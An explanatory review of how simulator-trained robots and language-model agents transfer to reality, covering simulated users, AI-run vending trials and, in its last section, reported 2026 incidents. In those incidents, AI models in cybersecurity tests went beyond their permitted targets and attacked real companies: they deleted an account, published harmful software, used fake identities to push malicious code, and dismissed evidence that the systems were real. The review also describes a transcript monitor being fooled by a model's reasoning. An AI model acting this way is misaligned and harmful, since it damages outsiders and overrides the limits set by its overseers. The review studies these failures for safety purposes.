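Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. A second simulator with hidden settings played the part of reality. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the engineers' initial guess for both was 1.0. Scores were negative, with higher ones better:

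| Training | Score on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no measurements | −771 |
| Random settings from 0.3 to 3.0, no measurements | −749 |
| Settings estimated from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Settings estimated from 50 measured runs | −337 |

The wide range helped very little, even though it included the true values. Once the researchers had measurements, randomizing widely around the estimates made the policy significantly worse. The likely reason is the same as in the box example. The researchers used a training method whose standard form gives the policy no memory, so the policy had to find a single compromise for all the pendulums.

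Measurement had an advantage in this test because only two numbers were unknown and the simulator's equations were exact. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to help more when the simulator omits a mechanism, such as play in a gear, that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. They advise measuring what can be measured and randomizing the rest, which fits the histories of the robot hand and the drone.

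### Finding which settings matter

A realistic simulator may have hundreds of settings, too many to tune together. In *What Went Wrong?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built COMPASS, a program that finds which settings cause the mismatch between the simulator and the real world. They tested it on a version of air hockey in which a robot arm hits one puck into another, and the second puck must avoid an obstacle and bounce off a wall into a goal. The simulator had 64 settings.

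COMPASS compares the pucks' paths in real and simulated shots. It then changes the simulator's settings at random, repeats the simulated shots, and trains a neural network to predict how each setting affects the mismatch. A penalty removes links that don't improve the predictions, leaving a causal graph from settings to mismatch. The program then adjusts the linked settings to bring the simulated paths closer to the real ones. Because it sets the values itself, it learns their effects in the simulator without confounding.

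A robot trained in the original simulator scored on 0% of real shots when the table's fan ran slowly and 20% when it ran fast. The best competing method reached 39% and 47%, and COMPASS reached 80% and 75%. These figures come from only five trained policies with ten shots each, and the competing method's results varied widely.

The graph applies only to the kind of shot that produced it. In a preliminary test between two simulators, COMPASS found that only the right wall's bounciness mattered, because the pucks almost always hit that wall. For a shot off the left wall, the simulator would still use the original guess for that wall's bounciness. The adjusted settings may also be wrong, since several combinations can produce similar paths. They might compensate for a mechanism missing from the simulator when reproducing the recorded shots, but mislead the robot about different ones.

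### A causal model among people

Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, transferred a causal graph instead of a policy. In a simulated conference, a program learned that time and place affect how crowded a spot is, that crowds and obstacles slow the robot, and that speed affects battery use. They kept these causal links but re-estimated all the probabilities from two minutes of real observations in each of two settings with 20 volunteers. In one, people queued along a corridor, and in the other they moved between food stations.

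The robot then planned longer routes around the crowds. It reached all 10 waypoints in the corridor and all 9 among the food stations. A standard shortest-path planner reached 3 of 9 and 2 of 6, respectively, on its own routes before it stopped.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for causal transfer. There were few real runs, and the standard planner had no information about where crowds form. A fairer comparison would have given that planner the same two minutes of data without the graph. The simulation's contribution was also limited. All the final probabilities came from real data, and the researchers could have drawn the graph by hand, since its arrows matched what they had expected. It hardly mattered here how closely the simulated people resembled real ones, but it would have if the robot had relied on their simulated reactions.

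The graph was more clearly useful in a simulated test of battery use. Obstacles slow the robot and also drain its battery through sudden manoeuvres. A robot recorded at full speed has usually met few obstacles, so the records understate how much battery a plan to drive at full speed would use. Predictions based on P(battery use|do(speed)) had smaller errors than those based on P(battery use|speed) at every frequency of obstacles the researchers tried.

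### Tracing a failure to single steps

When a policy fails in reality, engineers can usually find many differences from the simulation, most of them harmless. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the ones that caused the failure. In one example, an agent that won the video game Pong with a full score of 21 in its training environment scored 15 when the screen occasionally went black. The paper's main count is 15 blackouts, though an appendix counts ten in what appears to be the same run. Only two, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the drop in score. The first did not lead to a lost point until about step 600, so an engineer who looked only at the moment of failure would have missed it.

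The method replays the run with some steps repaired, meaning they follow the training environment's rules. It keeps chance events the same until the repair changes what happens. It divides the blame among the steps using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among the members of a team. Each step's share is the average amount that repairing it adds, over every order in which the steps could be repaired.

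For example, suppose repairing blackout A alone would recover 4 of the 6 lost points, repairing B alone would recover 1, and repairing both would recover all 6. A adds 4 points if repaired first and 5 if repaired second, so its share is the average, 4.5. B adds 1 if repaired first and 2 if repaired second, so its share is 1.5, and the two shares add up to the full 6 points.

A run of 1,750 steps has far too many combinations to try, so the method splits the run in half, estimates the share of each half, discards any part whose share is practically zero, and splits the rest again. It reaches single steps after 11 rounds. In 300-step runs of Pong, it needed 34 replays, while the same calculation without splitting needed about 4,200. In another game, where gusts of wind spoiled ten jumps in a 1,000-step run, repairing two of them restored the full score.

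Dividing works if only a few steps matter and their errors all shift the score in the same direction. If an error that raises the score and one that lowers it fell in the same half, they could cancel out, and the method would discard both.

The "real world" in all of these experiments was a modified simulator. The method has to return to an earlier moment, change one step and continue under the real rules, which nobody can do with a physical robot. Engineers could instead build a second simulator from real recordings, but they would then find only the causes it contained. The results still show why counting the differences between a simulator and the real world is a poor way to judge the simulator, because one with a hundred harmless errors can be better for training than one with a single error at a decisive moment.

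### What carries over from games

Programs have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and StarCraft. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, these programs trained in an exact replica of the test conditions. Their victories are therefore not evidence of transfer. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning's success in games with its limited use in real-world products. He and Xu cite an agent that trained for 2.5 billion frames to navigate simulated buildings. It became nearly perfect, but its skill didn't transfer to real buildings.

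An agent can learn a game's mechanisms, meaning rules such as how a bishop moves or how far a character jumps. This knowledge is useful elsewhere only if the same mechanisms operate there. Swift's knowledge of flight carried over because its simulator followed real physics and the researchers corrected the remaining errors. The rules of chess don't carry over to a negotiation or a war because neither has equivalent mechanisms.

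The other is skill at experimenting, which means trying an action, noticing the result and changing course. This skill can help even when the rules are different. The memory policies in robotics are the best physical evidence for it, and the agent that learned from recordings how to intervene on linked variables shows it in a small artificial system. He and Xu also describe algorithm distillation, which trains a network on complete records of other agents learning. The network then improves with practice on tasks that were not in the records.

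But these methods depend on training that covers the kinds of variation the agent will meet later, and on the Meta-World benchmark they performed poorly outside narrow families of tasks. The box-pushing robot, for example, has learned to test whether a table is slippery or rough. If somebody nailed the box to the table, the robot would classify the table as rough and keep pushing hard.

A researcher could distinguish learning the rules from learning to experiment by changing a rule without telling the agent, such as by reversing the steering in a racing game. An agent that knew only the original rules would keep crashing, while one that could experiment would crash at first and then recover, and the speed of its recovery would measure its skill at experimenting. Recovery would be good evidence that the agent can adapt within racing games, but weaker evidence that it could adapt when running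 a shop, where results take weeks to appear and depend on many things at once.

Games also let an agent experiment with little risk, because a player who loses can start again. An agent trained in a game may learn to test its brakes by driving at a wall, which is a quick and informative experiment if crashes have no consequences. Designers can penalize crashes heavily during training, but they have to know in advance which mistakes would be permanent in the real world.

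## Language-model agents trained with simulated users and workplaces

Like robots, language-model agents need a place to practice where their mistakes do no harm. An agent practicing on a live airline site could buy a real ticket, and one practicing in a real inbox could send the wrong email. Developers therefore build mock workplaces with copied software, scripted tools, and other language models playing the customers and colleagues. People are the hardest part of these workplaces to simulate, just as friction and contact are the hardest part of simulations for robots.

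### How developers build a mock workplace

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for agents that use a web browser. The builders first record people using a real site. A coding program writes a working copy from the recordings, and people review it, usually three to five times, until it behaves like the original. The builders then fill the copy's database with an invented person's data, such as the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, and a language model proposes tasks. A stronger model attempts the tasks while another plays the user, answering questions and sometimes adding requests. After each attempt, the system compares the database with its earlier state to check that the right records changed and no others, then resets it. The new agent learns by imitating the attempts that were correct and efficient and in which the model asked permission when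 it should have.

A language model can also replace the software itself. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys "text world models", which predict the web page, tool output or user's reply that would follow an action in a given situation. In one method it covers, a single model played the user, the agent and the environment, and produced over 90,000 practice steps without touching a real system. Coded copies of software apply the same rules every time, while generated ones are easier to extend to new situations but may contradict themselves. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues report that builders have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to check whether it resembles reality.

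### Observation, action, transition and reward

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the causes of the sim-to-real gap into four: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds (the transition), and what the results are worth (the reward).

| Part | Example of a failure | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A customer writes in Chinese, and the agent copies a Chinese word into a tool that accepts only English | Whom the agent meets |
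| Action | Two tools have the same name, and the agent picks the one with the wrong description | What the agent meets |
| Transition | A booking request times out, and the agent carries on as if it had worked | A mechanism |
| Reward | The agent uses a tool with a hidden fee, because training counted only correct answers | A mechanism |

The English-only tool follows the same rule in training and in reality, but training left out the customers whom that rule would affect. By contrast, a booking system that times out responds differently to the same request than it did in training. The four labels can overlap. If the agent listens to customers through faulty speech-recognition software, the observation gap is also a change of mechanism.

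Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, while Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. A company that compared the two models only in English would have chosen Qwen3-Next-80B, which made more errors with Chinese requests.

If the mix of customers differs between the simulation and the real world, as in the simulated shop with its price-sensitive customers, a developer can correct for this by reweighting, but only if each kind of simulated customer reacts as the real kind does. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that the user is part of the transition, since the agent's reply is the action and the user's next message is its result. A simulation whose users react too agreeably therefore has the wrong mechanism, and changing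 the mix of such users can't correct it.

### Simulated customers and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and gives the agent a database, tools and company policies. A language model normally plays the customer. They ran the same 165 tasks with 31 different models as the customer, and also with 451 people recruited online, in three separate groups that each covered all the tasks. The same agent served every customer, and the customers rated it afterwards.

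The researchers combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

```
USI = ( D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval ) / 6
```

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulated customers matched people in their style, in how they gave information, in how they dealt with uncertainty, and in how they reacted when things went wrong. For each behaviour, the score is

```
100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)
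```

where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, calculated over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulated ratings matched the human ones.

Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The models did worst on style, where none scored above 61 and people scored 87. GPT-4o shows the pattern:

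| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| are polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| switch to a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. An earlier study, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern in 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users. People tended to work through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts.

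The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with human customers and on up to 77.8% with simulated ones, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Testing with the most helpful simulator would therefore miss about two fifths of the failures. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier when they played the customer. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people made the tasks harder, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. The study didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so it can't show whether politeness, complete information or something else caused the difference.

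The simulated customers were also too generous in their ratings. GPT-5.1, which the researchers examined most closely, gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for completing the task. An agent trained to earn such ratings would learn little about what annoys real customers.

The test's automatic score, which checks whether the final database is exactly right, can't replace people's judgement. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of this disagreement may arise because customers can't see the database and might not notice that the agent changed the wrong order. But the check also can't detect whether a customer found the conversation exhausting, which is a reward gap in Liu and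 colleagues' sense.

The people in this study were role-playing, and a customer whose flight has really been cancelled may be less patient than a paid volunteer pretending to be in that situation. The true gap could therefore be larger than the measured one, at least for angry customers. The participants were also mostly English-speaking Americans.

### Coding and writing

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tests whether simulators reproduce the variety of real users' behaviour. The researchers took users' goals from real conversations with AI assistants and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model then described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups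 and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.028 between two sets of real users on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest simulator on coding, had a divergence from real users of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing. UserLM-8b, a smaller model, was closer to real users on writing, at 0.411, but it had trained on conversations that overlapped with the test.

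Simulators can go wrong by leaving out behaviour that is common among people or adding behaviour that is rare. A mixture of two simulators with different faults was closer to real users than either simulator alone. But most of the 24 simulators behaved alike, so developers who test an agent on several of them may get much less variety than they expect.

More capable models aren't reliably better at playing users. In Mehri and colleagues' tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters came closer to real users than one with 70 billion. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models imitated users more faithfully in the GPT series, but not reliably among other models. When they told a model how people behave, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

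### Training against a simulator and meeting people

An unrealistic simulator could still be useful for training, as some of the robot simulators were. Suh and colleagues tested this by training copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages. In the test, 283 people worked on pieces of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

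People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real users 58% of the time. The role-play training had looked successful in simulation because it raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the simulator used in training. With the simulator based on real users, that assistant scored only 72.9, while the one trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training is therefore an inexpensive way to detect some of this overfitting before testing with people.

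A larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant, but a larger model trained on real users' messages did. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that specially trained simulators did badly. The results probably differ because a simulator can imitate users well in one kind of task and poorly in another. A model trained on open-ended chat has learned how people ask for help with an essay, but τ-bench also requires it to remember an order number and follow detailed instructions.

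The benefit of training in simulation can also carry over to real people even when the change in behaviour doesn't. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports a test with 76 people of an assistant that had practised asking simulated users what they wanted. In simulation, training made the assistant ask more questions. With people, the trained version got better results than the untrained one, and they answered fewer questions, an average of 2.81 compared with 4.90.

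Other tests replace the people with another model. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, assistants improved whichever simulator they were trained with, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such results are weaker evidence about people, given how generously GPT-5.1 rated τ-bench conversations.

### From synthetic workplaces to real ones

Software is easier to copy than people, and the evidence for transfer from simulated software is better. Awadallah and colleagues built replicas of four websites, including GitHub and the recipe site Allrecipes, and trained a model on successful attempts in the replicas. Its success rate on the live sites was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a similar model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. Success rose on all four sites, although the live sites had advertisements, delays and layouts that the replicas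 lacked.

The comparison model had less training data, so some of those ten points may come from the extra practice rather than from the replicas' resemblance to the real sites. A fairer control would be a model trained for just as long on replicas of other sites. In the automated tests, the agents were also instructed not to take irreversible steps, such as completing a purchase. The results therefore support using replicas to teach an agent to navigate a site, but they don't measure how it handles irreversible actions, which replicas are most useful for practising.

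Researchers have mostly tested larger synthetic workplaces against other synthetic tests:

- Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, built a simulated customer-support organisation with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. Training there raised a model's success on new tasks in the same organisation from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points.
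- *AgentMercury* (2026) reports that practice in invented businesses improved a small model in seven of eight kinds of office work, including email and calendars. In the eighth, labelled CSM, its score fell from 9.2 to 5.6.
- *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reports large gains on what it calls real-world tests, but one of them is a successor to τ-bench, where a language model again plays the customer.

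These gains show that the models learned more than the quirks of one environment. But if the simulated customers in every environment are polite and volunteer their order numbers, testing a model across those environments won't show whether it can handle customers who behave differently. The drop in *AgentMercury* also shows that a model can improve on average while getting worse at the job a company wants it to do.

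One remedy is to build the simulated workplace from real materials. *WorkGenesis* (2026) describes 20,000 practice tasks built this way, and argues that without such materials an invented job may contain little more than the occupation's vocabulary. Real documents can make what an agent sees at work more realistic, including incomplete figures and awkward formats, but they are less useful for simulating how a client would respond to the finished report.

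### What a language model has already read

A language model starts with far more information about its target environment than a robot trained only in simulation, which learns nothing about the friction of a real table unless somebody measures it. The model's training text includes complaints, shop manuals, price lists and arguments with airlines, so it may provide information about customers that nobody put in the sandbox. An agent trained with only courteous simulated shoppers could therefore still predict that real ones will haggle. In terms of transport formulas, some of this text is passive observation of the target, and some of it reports real experiments.

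Such knowledge has the usual weaknesses of passive data. People write about unusual events more than ordinary ones, and a text may be out of date or describe a different market. An agent may also fail to use what it has learned. An employee at Anthropic asked an AI shopkeeper there for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. The shopkeeper and its AI manager were ready to go ahead, but a colleague then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law is public and was quite possibly covered in the model's training data, but nothing in the friendly request prompted the model to check.

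The model playing the customer has usually read much the same texts. If those texts give a wrong idea of how shoppers respond to a discount, the agent and its simulator may share the mistake, and practice will seem to confirm what the agent already believed. Suppose the agent's reading and the simulator each have a 70% chance of identifying the better of two plans. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is

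```
0.7 × 0.7 / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 84%
```

If both repeat the same source, it is still 70%. Shared errors are especially likely when one model plays the user, the agent and the environment.

Later training can also hide what a model learned from its pretraining text. Developers train models to be helpful and polite, which prepares them poorly to simulate an irritated customer. In a preliminary experiment on writing, Mehri and colleagues found that a small model imitated users better before this kind of training than after it. Real users' messages are therefore valuable for building simulators even when the underlying model was trained on a large part of the internet.

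### A simulated vending business and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has run both a simulated vending business and real ones. In its original Vending-Bench, according to The Decoder, an agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order products, stock the machine and set prices. When the agent writes to a wholesaler, GPT-4o generates the reply. One run takes about 2,000 interactions.

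In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Staff talked it into discounts and gifts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It agreed that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers were staff and dropped the discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

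The real shop was partly simulated too. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The money was real, and so were the customers, but they were employees of an AI company who enjoyed making the agent misbehave. A shop in a railway station would have had different customers, so its losses might have been smaller or had other causes.

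Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent running the shop could see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. An AI manager was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The manager ran on the same model as the agent and had many of the same blind spots. A simulator can share an agent's blind spots in a similar way.

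Even this improvement is hard to interpret, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic says it also helped that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* got their own machine, they found new ways to get things for free. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of more than $1,000 across offices and newsrooms.

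A controlled comparison between simulation and reality would require the same model, with the same tools and instructions, to run matched simulated and real shops over the same period, preferably several of each. The project did not do this, and is better evidence about which mechanisms a simulator needs. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) records seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of more than $14,000. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the later simulation draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. The drone engineers also improved their simulator by recording where it differed from reality.

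*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment led to real AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Andon Labs said at a 2026 conference that agents at its San Francisco store and Stockholm café had advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people (AI Engineer, 2026).

The same talk raised a problem that more realistic suppliers may not solve. In one simulation, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that withholds refunds because its customers are simulated might make more money than it would in reality, so its profit would be a poor guide to both its skill at running a shop and how it would treat real customers. Models can also mistake a real system for a simulated one.

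## Cases in which models took real systems for simulated ones

In 2026 several language models attacked real companies during safety tests, mostly after deciding that the companies were part of an exercise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four such incidents in its own records. It described three in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September it added the fourth and published a much longer analysis of what the models had believed.

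All four cases happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and find information hidden there. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the models could reach the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that block attacks in its released products, as testers usually do to measure everything a model can do.

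### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the information on its assigned target, a fictional company. In four runs, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model then got into a real security company's database.

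A model that Anthropic uses only for internal research lost its target, a practice machine, when the machine shut down on schedule. While looking for it, the model broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work. It later got into an outsider's system and read one person's private information, and it tried to quit eight times in all.

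### An honest mistake or biased reasoning

Anthropic first explained the incidents as an understandable mistake by the models. It called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. Anthropic also pointed out that a realistic target is not clear evidence that the target is real, because people who build these exercises make them realistic on purpose.

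In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which a model pursues the task even though others could get hurt.

The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took each response that the model had received from outside systems and showed it, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only 1% as signs of one. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

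This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the fresh copies didn't know that the operator had promised a simulation. A model that trusts its operator should need more evidence to conclude that a system is real, but not an unlimited amount. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each response it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds in favour of reality start at 1 to 99 and double with each response, reaching 128 to 99 after seven. The model would need more than seven in practice, because the responses are not independent (a builder who can fake one website convincingly can probably fake ten), but Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions without concluding that the systems were real.

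The model also took evidence that the systems were real as a sign that the simulation was good. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted characters. Early on, it had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

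Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it said yes up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the software, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never said yes, although evidence that the systems were real had been growing. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers said that the operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its plans only 7% of the time.

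Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weaker evidence. They described a real environment at 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, but their descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic doesn't treat the result as decisive. A more practical test used a monitoring program that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the actions and their results, but about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

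The other three cases differ from this one. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it wasn't. It was also biased, judging 31% of the evidence from that period to be real when fresh copies judged 66% to be, but it admitted this when researchers asked. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real and assumed it had agreed to take part. The early version of Opus 4.6 never mentioned a simulation in its reasoning and treated the outside machines as part of the exercise. So only two of the four models mistook reality for a simulation, while Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 were wrong about what they had permission to attack.

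### Changing the evidence and rerunning the model

A model's answers about its beliefs are observations and may not show what caused its actions, so Anthropic's researchers intervened. They cut a transcript at a chosen point, changed the evidence in it, let the model continue many times and counted how often it still acted against the real system. In causal notation, they estimated P(attack|do(evidence)).

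For Opus 4.7 they inserted either a sign that the target was real or a sign that access was forbidden:

| Change to the transcript | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Whether the target was real made almost no difference, which fits the model's statement that it already knew. The 23% figure understates the notice's effect, because in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. More intrusive actions fell from 21% to 2%.

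With Mythos 5, by contrast, adding signs of reality just before it committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one rerun it noted that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and proceeded "regardless". Only a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet, and not a copy, stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

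The timing of a warning also mattered. A reminder to leave all unnamed systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own steps came after it. Anthropic suspects that once a model has started on a course, it keeps finding reasons to continue.

The research model had looked like the encouraging case because it stopped without prompting, but when Anthropic reran it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its choices were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. When it had a permitted way to end an impossible task, though, it always quit within four steps of discovering that its target was gone.

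In these experiments, each rerun began partway through a transcript in which the model had often already misbehaved, and another model simulated the outside systems' responses. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more reliable than the rates.

### A British test with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access, so no one had misled them about the connection. AISI's *Incident Report* states that models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst one, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real developer's project and used false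 identities to press for its approval, calling the people it was deceiving "personas".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence it would take to stop the model from attacking. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every rerun even with all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns.

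This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped the model. The most likely explanation is where the statements appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the response the model had just received, while AISI put its statements in a long summary of earlier work. Anthropic's reminders also became much less effective after a few steps. If this explanation is right, even a clear statement about the environment may protect outsiders only for a short time after the model receives it.

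Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in five of the six other models they compared, though it was usually smaller. They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the developer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use such assistants. All 15 kinds favoured a simulation, whereas mere carelessness should also have produced some bad arguments for reality.

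### Knowing which environment one is in

Every transport formula assumes that the agent knows which environment it is in. The New York officials could reweight the Los Angeles trial because they knew that their patients lived in New York. A model in a sandbox that accidentally gives access to real systems has to work out for itself whether a system is real, and in these cases the models did so badly or didn't try.

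Their knowledge of software transferred very well. Real systems responded to their actions much as practice machines would have, which is why the attacks succeeded. The difference lay further along the causal chain:

```
in the sandbox:   harm to others = 0
in reality:       harm to others = f(action, owner of the system, u)
```

In a selection diagram, the selection node points to harm. The models could not have learned the second line from a sandbox in which nobody gets hurt, but they had read about such attacks in their training text. Mythos 5 correctly stated what its software would do on the real internet, then acted as if the first line applied. It had mainly carried over the assumption that effects in a sandbox don't matter, rather than a false belief about what an effect would be.

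Being unsure whether an environment is real doesn't justify assuming that it's simulated. Suppose completing an exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company does harm worth 1,000. Attacking makes sense only if the chance that the company is real is below 0.1%. When researchers asked Mythos 5 for that chance, it once answered 5%, which implies an expected harm of 50. After they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its answer to 1 or 2% at most. Even 1% implies an expected harm of 10, whereas by stopping it would have given up at most one exercise, worth 1.

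A model this cautious could still be useful in a cybersecurity exercise, because it could attack the machine it was assigned. It would need to hold back only from systems that nobody had named, which turned out to be the real ones.

Models may take real systems for simulated ones partly because most of their training environments are simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards assuming a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or program was fake. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's card because this was "a sandbox anyway". The model was right about the sandbox each time, so the outcomes could not have corrected its reasoning.

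This explanation is incomplete. In the kinds of task where the behaviour occurred, its rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, so the training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which Anthropic started from the same intermediate version as the released Mythos 5 and continued training with a wider set of exercises about respecting limits. These include impossible tasks where the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, the resulting model averaged 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

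### A simulated replication and its confound

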